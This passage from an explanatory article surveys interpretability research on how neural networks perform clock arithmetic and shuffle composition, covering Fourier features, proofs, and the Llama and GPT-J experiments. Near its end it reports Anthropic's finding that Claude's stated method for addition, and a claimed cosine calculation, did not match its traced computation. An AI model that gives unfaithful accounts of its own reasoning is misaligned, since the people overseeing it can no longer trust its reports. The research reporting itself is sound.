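The scores in that calculation are so small that the right answer would get a probability of only 2.2% on the circle and 2.8% on the simplex, compared with 1% for guessing. With scores ten times larger, the probabilities are 8% and 99.6%. A single circle therefore works poorly for a network that has to give the right answer a high probability, for the same reason that one circle was not enough for the Clock. Several circles are a plausible compromise, since the five in Nanda and colleagues' network take ten dimensions, while a simplex for 113 answers would take 112.

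The same penalty may explain why an embedding reduces the number of frequencies, which McCracken and colleagues could not account for. An embedding followed by the neurons' input weights is also a product of two matrices, so the penalty applies to the two directions that each additional circle adds. There is no such product when one-hot inputs feed straight into the neurons. Tan and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it wouldn't explain why a second layer of neurons has a similar effect.

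Their explanation of why the points form an evenly spaced circle depends on a stronger assumption, that the output weights already lie in a plane. This assumption comes from observation and is not derived from the theory. If it holds, even spacing within the plane gives the lowest loss. The corrections that training makes to the embedding also lie in a matching plane, and weight decay removes any part of the embedding outside it.

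### The conditions behind the proofs

All of these results start from one-hot inputs, and none of them covers attention. Their other conditions differ.

| Work | Result | Function in the neurons | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | Waves chosen by hand give the right sums | Square | Many neurons, random phases |
| Morwani and colleagues | Waves give the largest margin | Square | Full table, prime modulus, at least 4(p − 1) neurons, size measured by cubes |
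| He and colleagues | Phases align and one frequency wins in each neuron | Mainly square | Full table, small starting weights, early training |
| Wang and colleagues | Frequencies grow separately | Smooth, with a squared component | Small starting weights, early training |
| Tan and colleagues | A circle costs less than a simplex | ReLU | Output weights in a plane, weight decay |

The margin theorem describes an ideal end point and the growth equations describe the beginning of training, but neither covers the middle, where grokking happens. Wang and colleagues estimate the error from training on only part of the table, but they don't claim that their approximation lasts throughout training. The evidence for the middle is experimental. When He and colleagues trained on 75% of the table, by the end of memorisation each neuron had a main frequency mixed with noise at other frequencies. Weight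 decay then slowly removed the noise.

The proofs cover only networks without attention, which limits their use in the dispute over the Clock. In these networks, each neuron receives a sum of two waves, and the nonlinear function multiplies them. The theory can therefore explain why waves appear in networks that average their inputs, but not when attention learns to multiply those inputs. It also doesn't predict how many frequencies a transformer will keep.

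### A quirk of particular runs, or a consequence of the task and the parts

The best evidence that sine waves come from the task, rather than from neural networks in general, is that a network trained on a different task learned different patterns. Wang and colleagues applied their method to XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so that 5 (101) and 3 (011) give 6 (110). The patterns that XOR only multiplies by a constant are lists of +1s and −1s, known as Hadamard patterns. They predicted from the XOR table alone that these patterns would appear in the weights, then trained a network on the numbers from 0 to 63 and found them.

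Morwani and colleagues construct a squaring network that answers every sum correctly without sparse waves, but its margin is smaller than that of a wave network with weights of the same size. Waves become likely when the table is built from shifts, the nonlinear function is not odd, and training favours a large margin for the size of the weights.

Each of these can fail. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained without weight decay does not always settle on one frequency. The strength of weight decay can also determine whether a network generalises. Wang and colleagues trained modulus-113 networks with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong. Without weight decay, the networks only memorised the training data; with a moderate amount, they answered unseen sums almost perfectly; and with too much, they learned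 nothing. Gromov's networks generalised without weight decay, but he used a different loss and correct labels.

At least in wide single-layer networks with suitable training, the sine-wave solution follows from the task and the network's components, and chance mainly decides which frequency each neuron gets. The same is probably true of transformers, but it has not been proven; the evidence is how regularly the waves appear in experiments.

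## How much of the network the explanations cover

Most accounts of modular-addition networks describe the inputs and outputs of the neuron layer, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs. Zhong and colleagues ran every pair of inputs through a Pizza network and established from the results that its neurons double the midpoint's angle. Yip and colleagues object that a record of such results is no shorter than the behaviour it describes, and that anyone could compile it without understanding the neurons.

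They sought to explain the doubling in constant-attention transformers that add modulo 59. They conclude that the neurons approximate an integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve.

### One rectangle per neuron

Nearly every neuron in these networks responds mainly to one frequency. The neuron receives cos(t + φ) multiplied by the Pizza's distance factor, where t is the average of the two numbers' angles on that frequency's circle and φ is the neuron's phase. Its weight for a candidate answer at angle C follows cos(C + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase, as He and colleagues' theory of training also predicts. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this relation explained more than 99% of the variance in the output phases of the frequency-12 neurons.

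ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the absolute-value half does the doubling. In that half, a neuron contributes |cos(t + φ)| cos(C + 2φ) times the strength of its weights. Plotted against φ, the first part of this product is a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with the curve's value at its phase as the height and its strength as the width. With enough neurons, the total approaches the area under the curve. For the answer 0, where C is 0, that area is

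∫ |cos(x/2 + φ)| cos(2φ) dφ = (4/3) cos x

with φ running from −π to π and x standing for 2t, the sum of the two angles. For any other answer, x − C takes the place of x, which gives the Clock's score, (4/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

The identity works because an absolute value folds the negative half of a wave upwards. The folded wave |cos θ| repeats every half-turn, so it contains only even frequencies:

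|cos θ| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos 2θ − (4/15π) cos 4θ + …

Multiplying by cos 2φ and summing over the whole circle cancels everything except the cos 2θ term. Since θ = x/2 + φ, doubling it gives x + 2φ, which turns the average angle x/2 into the full sum x.

Five neurons are enough to show this. For 10 + 5 on the 12-hour dial, the average angle is 225° and the right answer, 3, is at 90°. Suppose the neurons' phases are 72° apart and each rectangle is 2π/5, or about 1.257, wide.

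| Phase φ | Size of cos(225° + φ), ignoring its sign | Weight cos(90° + 2φ) | Area of rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.454 | −0.588 | −0.335 |
| 144° | 0.988 | 0.951 | 1.180 |
| 216° | 0.156 | −0.951 | −0.187 |
| 288° | 0.891 | 0.588 | 0.658 |
| Total | | | 1.316 |

The exact integral is 1.333, so the five-rectangle approximation is off by 1.3%. The same neurons give 2 a score of 1.123 and 4 a score of 1.157. The exact value for both is 1.155, and 3 still has the highest score. The distance factor for this pair, 0.259, scales all the scores equally. The error depends on where the average angle falls relative to the phases, and is at most about 11% of the peak.

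The Pizza's absolute-value shortcut, described earlier as |cos t| − |sin t| and its partner with the axes turned by 45°, is the same sum with eight ReLU neurons at phases 45° apart. Zhong and colleagues' trained networks did not match that arrangement, and the integral shows that they didn't need to, because any set of phases that covers the circle well enough will work.

### Explanations that make proofs cheaper

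Yip and colleagues measured how much their account explains using a test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is. Researchers who understand how the network works should be able to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. An explanation is better when its proof takes less computation and guarantees an accuracy closer to the true one.

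Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.9%. Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. But the networks attend mostly to the larger numbers, with attention increasing about 3.4-fold for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. A proof can therefore cover the largest number, the last number and one competitor at a time, instead of every combination of four. This proof took about 34 million operations and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. A shorter one took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70%.

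The guarantee drops because a proof must hold even if everything the explanation leaves out takes the most damaging values possible, which is a harsher test than an ordinary ablation. Small unexplained effects in different parts of a network may cancel each other in practice, but without knowing how they combine, one has to assume that they add up. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) still recommends the method for judging any causal account of a network, however researchers arrived at it, because one proof tests accuracy and simplicity together.

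For the modulo-59 networks, sending all 3,481 pairs through the neurons' 512 × 128 table of input weights takes about 228 million multiplications. Yip and colleagues aimed for an amount of computation proportional to the number of weights plus the number of pairs, which is about 69,000. Their bound on the rectangles takes even less, because one pass over the neurons covers every a, b and c. The bound relies on the curve's slope never exceeding 2, which means that within a rectangle the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the neuron's phase.

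The main network has four key frequencies, 12, 18, 21 and 22. Yip and colleagues measured the rectangles' error by trying every input, and found it was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size. With less computation, they could prove only that the error was at most 48% to 70%. That is better than an empty explanation that sets every integral to zero, which would be off by 100%, but it doesn't prove that the network adds correctly. If the four waves were equally strong, errors as large as the bound allows could eliminate the right answer's lead over the answer three places away.

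The measured error is much smaller than the guaranteed one because of how the phases are spaced. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, or about 3°, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Points scattered at random on a circle would also have gaps with a standard deviation close to their mean, although Yip and colleagues call the spacing roughly uniform. Neurons with random phases and equal strengths would typically miss the integral by about 30%, several times the measured error. The trained network's rectangles must therefore be arranged better than chance, either because neurons in sparse regions are stronger or because crowded stretches offset empty ones nearby. Yip and colleagues say they do not know how to account for this balancing efficiently. The rectangles explain what the neurons compute and roughly why it works, but not why the error is so small.

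The bound also covers only the absolute-value half of each neuron. It leaves out the other half, as well as the neurons' constant terms and the connection that bypasses the neurons. Yip and colleagues list these as future work, along with a description of the whole layer that someone could check with as little computation as they intended.

The explanation fits most of the networks. In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the integral requires. Those 100 networks contained 358 groups of neurons sharing a key frequency, and in 82% of the groups, all the measured errors were below 10%.

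### Why some Pizzas score like Clocks

The other half of the ReLU, x/2, carries the weaker second wave, which has twice the main frequency. This wave makes these networks' scores resemble a Clock's. Yip and colleagues' analysis of the phases explains how it reaches the scores.

The x/2 half only passes on a weighted sum. The neuron's main wave has phase φ and its output weights have phase 2φ, so the two drift in and out of step from one neuron to the next, and their products cancel. The second wave has phase 2φ plus half a turn. It is therefore exactly opposed to the output weights in every neuron, and its contributions add up to the same correction that an accompanying circle supplies. Together, the two halves of the ReLU multiply the Clock's score by

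|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − r cos(w(a − b))

where r is the relative strength of the correction. If r is one third, this factor stays between 0.33 and 0.71. The Clock formula would then explain 98% of the variance in the scores and the Pizza formula 89%, close to the 98% and 86% that Yip and colleagues measured, so even a modest correction is enough to produce the resemblance.

### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

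The danger of settling for a formula that fits is clearer in a related task, where two research teams interpreted the same kind of network differently. The networks learn to combine two shuffles of five cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 shuffles, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. Shuffles and clock arithmetic are both what mathematicians call groups, but order matters only when combining shuffles. The networks have one layer of neurons and no attention.

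Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group and includes the Clock as a special case. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element of the group so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The matrix for an hour on a clock is a 2 × 2 rotation built from the cosine and sine of the hour's angle, and multiplying two of these matrices reproduces the angle-addition identities. For shuffles of five cards, the networks mostly used a representation with 4 × 4 matrices, along with a number that is 1 if a shuffle amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if it amounts to an odd number.

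In this account, the network looks up the two matrices and multiplies them in its neurons. It then multiplies the product by each candidate answer's inverse and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is largest for the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues supported this with tests like those Nanda and colleagues used for the Clock. The two representations predicted two patterns in the scores, and these explained 84.8% of the variance. Replacing the neurons' outputs with the entries of the product matrix reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the two patterns from the scores made the network worse than random guessing. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all the networks they trained, on seven groups, implement the algorithm. But finding the product matrix in the neurons doesn't show that the neurons multiplied two matrices to get it, just as finding cos(w(a + b)) in a modular-addition network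 doesn't show that it multiplied sines and cosines.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on shuffles of five and six cards. They found no sign of matrix multiplication apart from the 1 or −1, but noticed that most neurons respond to only a few distinct values. Each value corresponds to a coset, which here is a set of shuffles that put a particular card in the same position.

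For instance, one neuron might help to determine whether the card that starts in position 1 ends in position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to one of five intermediate positions, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on which. The second shuffle fills position 5 from one of the same five positions, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on which. The two values add up to zero exactly when the positions match, meaning the card ends in position 5. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. Together, the 25 combinations of a starting and a final position identify the overall shuffle.

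Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. They say the scores match the matrix formula because counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives numbers that correlate with it. In 126 of the 128 networks they tested, deleting every neuron whose values didn't concentrate on cosets left the accuracy unchanged. They also made changes that their theory predicted would either damage the networks' answers or leave them intact, and the results matched the predictions. They conclude that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

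### The same tests on a network without cosets

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated those interventions on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only exact cosets are single numbers and the whole set, though there are also approximate cosets. Stander and colleagues' mechanism therefore cannot operate in these networks, and if the interventions detected that mechanism, they should have given different results.

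| Change to the network | Accuracy on shuffles (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results follow the same pattern in both columns. The last change, replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, had looked like especially good evidence for cosets because it reduced the loss, which Stander and colleagues could not explain with the matrix account. But it also reduced the loss for addition. Wu and colleagues explain that the x/2 half of the ReLU largely cancels in both tasks, so switching to the absolute value roughly doubles the useful signal. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the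 results are consistent with it and with several other accounts.

### What both accounts missed

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The matrices of a representation can move a small set of points among themselves. For four cards, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix moves the corners as the shuffle moves the cards. For five cards, one such set is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, and all the neurons measure the points' positions along the same line. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example are one possible set of positions.

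In terms of cards, this leads to a scoring rule that a person can follow by hand. Each intermediate position has a fixed value, and a candidate answer sends every card to some final position. For each card, the person takes the value of the intermediate position from which the second shuffle fills that final position, then subtracts the value of the position where the first shuffle puts the card. If the difference is positive, the candidate loses that many points.

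Suppose there are three cards, and positions 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1. The first shuffle swaps positions 1 and 2, and the second swaps positions 2 and 3. The right answer sends card 1 to position 3, card 2 to position 1 and card 3 to position 2. All its differences are zero, so it loses no points. The candidate that leaves every card in place has differences of 1, −2 and 1, and it loses two points.

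The correct answer always gets the highest score under this rule. For any candidate, the differences add up to zero because both sets of positions include each position once. Unless all the differences are zero, at least one must be positive, and the candidate loses points. This argument works only if every neuron uses the same values, which the coset account did not require. If neurons used different values, the differences might not add up to zero, and a wrong answer might not lose points. The coset account also did not specify how the output weights relate to the input weights, and it left out the constant term added to each score. The matrix account identified the right representations but did not explain what the ReLU does.

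The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one representation with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest set of points has 5 members for the first representation and 10 for the second. Since a network needs a neuron for every pair of points, the first takes at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

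### A guarantee for about half the networks

Wu and colleagues then applied Gross and colleagues' test to 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. For each network, their program builds an idealised copy that follows the rule exactly. The copy's score for the right answer leads the other scores by the same amount for every pair of shuffles, so the program needs to run the copy only once to measure the lead. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. Wherever the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

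The check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, and the average guarantee over all 100 networks was 50.4%. A similar check based on cosets guaranteed 0% in every experiment. Its idealised networks gave the right answers some lead over the wrong ones, but the possible difference between the idealised and real networks was always larger than that lead.

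The reduction in proof time from 2.20 seconds to 0.75 is evidence for the explanation because it depends on the explanation being right about the particular network. The program does not assume the explanation is correct, so a false description can only weaken the guarantee. The threefold saving is small and has no practical use in itself.

When the program guarantees nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because it depends partly on how the informal explanation was turned into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when they did this for cosets. The neurons in every network they examined do concentrate on cosets and use the representations that Chughtai and colleagues identified. The 0% therefore shows that the coset account, as Wu and colleagues formalised it, is too incomplete to support a guarantee, not that it is false.

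Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good guarantee and found that many did not follow the rule. In some, the neurons did not all use the same line, and these networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. When Wu and colleagues excluded both kinds, 55 networks remained, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, although all the networks show the patterns that the two earlier accounts describe.

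People can understand all three accounts. The matrix algorithm takes three steps, a mathematician can verify it in a few lines, and it would give the right answer to every sum or shuffle. But none of this shows that the networks multiply matrices, and the best available evidence indicates that they don't. An explanation can also be only partly faithful to the network. Chughtai and colleagues were right about what the embeddings contain, and Stander and colleagues were right about how individual neurons respond. Both groups had about the best conditions that anyone interpreting a neural network can hope for, since the networks were small, the tasks had a complete mathematical theory, and they could test every input.

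The same method has been less successful for modular addition. To follow the rule for shuffles exactly on a circle of 59 points, a network would need one neuron for each pair of points, or 3,481 neurons for a single frequency. Yip and colleagues' networks had 512 neurons for all their frequencies. Wu and colleagues point out that the integral needs fewer neurons because it uses one phase per neuron instead of a pair of points, but it introduces the distance factor, so the network has to use several circles. They suspect that some of the shuffle networks they could not explain also save neurons by approximating a sum over all the pairs with only some of them.

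## What language models trained on human text do with clock arithmetic

Nobody showed the small networks how people add, but language models train on text full of calendars, timetables and explanations of arithmetic, so their method might be closer to ours. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. Given the question "What month is six months after August?", the model in effect turned August into 8, added 6 to get 14, and turned 14 into February. The bilinguals in the month experiment described much the same steps, but Llama does the addition with Fourier features.

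### Errors at the end of the year

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama to add a number of months, days or hours to a given month, weekday or hour on the 24-hour clock. The number added (the offset) was at most two full cycles. For offsets within one cycle, Llama answered 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Across all offsets, it answered 65%, 71% and 71% correctly.

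Most of the errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle. Llama was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time when it fell in a later year. Long offsets explain part of the drop, but even with offsets of 12 or less, Llama correctly answered only about two-thirds of the questions that passed December. A model that adds and then subtracts 12 has an extra step to get wrong when the answer passes December, while a model that moves round a circle of months should do equally well either way.

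Llama did worse on the same problem in mathematical notation than on the calendar questions, even when the sums were in the same range. Feucht and colleagues asked it 1,000 questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", and it did badly for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. Accuracy on the calendar questions also depended on their wording, and fell from 81% to 19% when the question was which month a pregnant woman would give birth in.

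### The circle that the model does not turn

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama) and updates the list at each layer. Llama's lists for month names form a circle, as earlier researchers had found in language models. An obvious guess is that the model adds six months to August by rotating its list half a turn around the circle.

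Feucht and colleagues looked for this rotation at the last token of the question, where the answer forms. They found that the model combines the month and the offset in layer 18 of 32, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. The circle of months therefore appears only after the model has done the sum, so the model is unlikely to use it to add.

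They located the addition by patching, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one question into another. They searched for a few directions in the list of values that carried only the starting month. Copying those directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, two months after October. Just before the neurons of layer 18, this swap worked 93% of the time, and a similar swap for the offset worked 97% of the time. Just after those neurons, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could swap the whole answer instead.

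### Moving a sum between questions

The results looked similar for ordinary sums such as 6 + 8, so Feucht and colleagues tried patching between the two kinds of question. They copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated month question. If Llama uses ordinary addition for months, its later layers should turn this 14 into February. The later layers did so about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. The same test succeeded at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.

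In the other direction, they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition question, and the model answered 14. This is stronger evidence, because a model that had computed February directly would have had no 14 to copy. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but copying them produced different numbers. The output was the expected sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and it was never a month.

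Patching also showed that many errors arise after the addition, when the model has to turn the sum into a month. For example, Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but the sum it had computed was often the correct one, 30. For month questions that the model answered incorrectly, the patch produced the right sum 63% of the time.

### Several dials, none with twelve hours

To find out how Llama represents the 14, Feucht and colleagues searched for waves in its internal values during ordinary addition. They found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, where a period is the distance after which a wave repeats, like the 12 hours of a clock's hour hand. The same waves appeared when the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours, so it was using periods that suit decimal numbers rather than the natural periods of 12, 7 and 24.

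*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from Goodfire, where part of the team works, explains the calculation of 6 + 8 one circle at a time.

| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum on this circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Each row is a sum in modular addition. So Llama does use clock arithmetic, but on several small dials at once, none of which has 12 positions. The three dials in the table determine only the last digit of the answer, so they cannot distinguish 14 from 4. The longer periods can distinguish them. For example, 4 and 14 are opposite each other on a dial of 20.

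The circles may also explain why patching sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds in calendar questions, because the sums are always small. Patching only these circles into an addition question would then provide little information to distinguish 14 from 114.

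Goodfire says that representing a number by a group of circles probably seems like "an alien solution", but that it is a common mathematical technique called Fourier decomposition. Llama's periods are less alien than the technique. A wave of period 10 carries the same information as the last digit of a decimal number, whereas the key frequencies of the modulus-113 network had no connection with the number ten. Human text seems to have influenced which waves Llama uses, although small networks learn to use waves without it.

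### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding by selecting those in layer 18 that write mainly to the directions carrying the answer. They found 28 for ordinary addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. By the same test, 16 neurons mattered for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. Each of the 28 responds at one of the six periods and writes to the circle with that period.

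The next table gives the model's accuracy when they switched off either the 28 neurons or all the others in layer 18. The calendar questions use offsets within one cycle. (The starting accuracies differ slightly from those given earlier, by about four points for hours.)

| Question | Intact model | Only the 28 left in layer 18 | Without the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
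| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

These 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to the sums. Accuracy without them is still well above guessing, so other parts of the model also contribute. The test that keeps only these neurons in layer 18 leaves every other layer intact. In that test, most of the new addition errors came when both numbers were large, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods.

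Unlike the ReLU neurons in the small networks, each of Llama's neurons computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other sum. It can therefore multiply one input by another without attention. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depends mainly on the starting hour or month and the other mainly on the offset. In one neuron of period 5, for instance, one factor responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five.

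The Clock algorithm needs products like these. Feucht and colleagues show that the outputs of neurons with the same period add like vectors, and that the sum points to roughly the right place on the circle, but they do not claim that the neurons follow the algorithm's trigonometric identities. Two neurons of period 2 separate odd sums from even ones. When the researchers switched off just those two, the model gave more probability to the neighbours of the right answer.

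A transformer can also learn to use one set of neurons for several kinds of question without training on human text. *Assign and Add* describes a small transformer trained only on addition modulo 59. The two numbers could appear directly or as variables, such as b after "b = 17", and the same neurons did the adding in both cases.

### Changing the sum by hand

If the circles encode the sum, changing the model's positions on them should change its answer. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Feucht and colleagues moved the model's internal values to the positions for 6 on each circle and checked whether it answered June. Averaged over many questions, this steering worked for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, even though they had located the circles using addition alone.

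However, they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Results also varied by question. Steering worked for most target months when the question was "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that the circles in layer 18 do not fully control what later layers do, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The experiment shows that later layers can respond to the circles, but it is weaker evidence that they depend on the circles at their natural size.

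A follow-up experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit. It extended the month questions to sums as large as 96, on which Llama was right only 36.3% of the time. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights on correct answers for sums up to 24, and accuracy on the full set rose to 71.9%. The waves with decimal periods became cleaner and the others hardly changed, so the training did not produce a wave with a period of twelve.

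Todd and colleagues then trained the extra weights, without using any answers, solely to bring the representations of the starting month and the offset closer to perfect circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. This raised accuracy to 73.3%, which suggests that the circles are closely connected to the model's method. But when they copied the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy reached only 37.3%, and copying random directions had just as little effect. Copying the 16 directions that training had changed most recovered most of the gain. Training towards better circles had therefore also changed something outside them that was necessary for the improvement.

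### From 14 to February

Llama broadly follows the method many people use, which is to add and then wrap round. Although Feucht and colleagues asked their questions in English, the model behaved more like the bilinguals in the month experiment than like the English speakers.

The second half of the outline is less certain, because Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model gets from 14 to February. It might subtract 12, as a person would, or it might have learned separately that 14 goes with February, 15 with March and so on. Accuracy was 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. Either method could produce that decline, since sums above 24 need a second subtraction and are probably rarer in ordinary text.

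The conversion from names to numbers is also less clear for weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday sums into addition questions, the results were consistently four too high, as if Monday were day 5. Steering, however, worked best with Saturday as day 0. They suggest that weekdays have no standard numbering, and do not claim to understand the one the model uses. They are confident only that the same neurons take part, because switching them off damages the answers.

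All of this evidence comes from one fairly small model and from questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues leave out questions such as "what month is four months before July?", the kind that most clearly separated the two groups in the month experiment.

### Ordinary addition in three models

The evidence for waves in ordinary addition covers more models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively. Each model represented numbers along what they call a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line records a number's size, and each circle records its remainder after division by that circle's period.

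To test whether GPT-J uses a helix, researchers replaced its internal values for a number with values calculated from the helix. The helix describes each number with only nine quantities, but these replacements had 86% of the effect of copying in the model's actual values. Replacements based on the nine directions in which the values varied most had 74% of that effect, and those based on a nine-term polynomial had 37%. On some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation, so GPT-J probably also represents numbers in other ways.

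Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. This conclusion goes further than the measurements, because a helix for a + b could appear however the model combined a and b, just as waves of the sum do in small networks. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that would use the trigonometric identities, and they offer those identities as a hypothesis. They found weaker evidence for the sum's helix in Llama and suspect that Llama's multiplying neurons are the reason.

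They compare the circles to decimal digits, which they describe as a kind of helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. They guess that models use circles for accuracy, just as people use digits instead of slide rules. A position on a long line is easy to misread by one, whereas a dial with only two or ten positions keeps neighbouring numbers well apart. The comparison makes the representation seem more familiar, although someone adding on paper carries between columns, and separate dials don't need to carry.

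### The method a model describes

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model answered 95, and its written explanation described the standard school method of carrying the 1. When researchers traced the computation, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the total, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. A rough total of about 92 and a last digit of 5, for instance, would be enough to determine the answer, 95.

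Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, so part of this method is also clock arithmetic. The whole method may be the same kind of procedure that the other researchers describe in terms of waves, in which waves with short periods give the last digit and waves with longer periods give the approximate size. But Anthropic used different tools on a different model and does not mention waves in its account.

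Anthropic suggests that the two methods differ because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to produce sums directly. The model's description of the school method is therefore poor evidence of how it added, though it is good evidence of what the training text contains. In the month experiment, people's reports of their strategies were stronger evidence because their response times matched the reports.

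This is a single worked example, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short questions, so some carrying could have gone unnoticed. The mismatch also concerns answers that the model gives immediately. When a model writes out its working first, the written steps can become part of the computation. Anthropic found that Claude's written steps for the square root of 0.64 matched its internal computation, but it found no trace of the calculation that Claude claimed to have done for the cosine of a large number.

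## Would a person design it, and does that settle whether it is interpretable

Llama learned from human text and adds with waves, but that doesn't show that people would design such a method. Many readers assume they wouldn't. Quanta Magazine wrote that "human neurons just don't think like that". The Clock also surprised the researchers who found it. In the first write-up of the work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) say that the algorithm "somehow involves Discrete Fourier Transforms and trig identities?!" Nanda still calls it unexpected in a later review of the same work.

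Surprise at the algorithm is weak evidence that a person wouldn't design it, because people can fail to predict a method they would have reached if they had faced the same problem. Nanda has said that a researcher he knows roughly predicted the algorithm. A second-hand report, possibly about the same person, describes someone who worked it out when asked how they would solve the problem if they were a transformer. These are anecdotes, but they fit what we find when we look closely at the problem the network faces.

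### A person with 113 meaningless symbols

Suppose someone receives 113 unfamiliar symbols and a table showing the sum of each pair. At first they can't add two symbols as numbers and subtract 113, because they don't know which number each symbol stands for. But they could start with the symbol that leaves the others unchanged when added, and keep adding one other symbol. Because 113 is prime, this takes them through every symbol before returning to the start. They could then number the symbols from 0 in that order and add those numbers, subtracting 113 whenever the total is 113 or more.

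The order depends on which symbol the person picked. On the 12-hour dial, repeatedly adding 5 gives the hours in their order round the circle at frequency 5. With the modulus 113, each of the 112 possible choices gives the order of the numbers round a circle at some frequency, so picking a symbol amounts to picking a frequency. Nothing in the table makes one choice better than another. The person and the network both have to find a ring first, but the person then counts places along it, while the network works with coordinates.

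### Why waves suit this input

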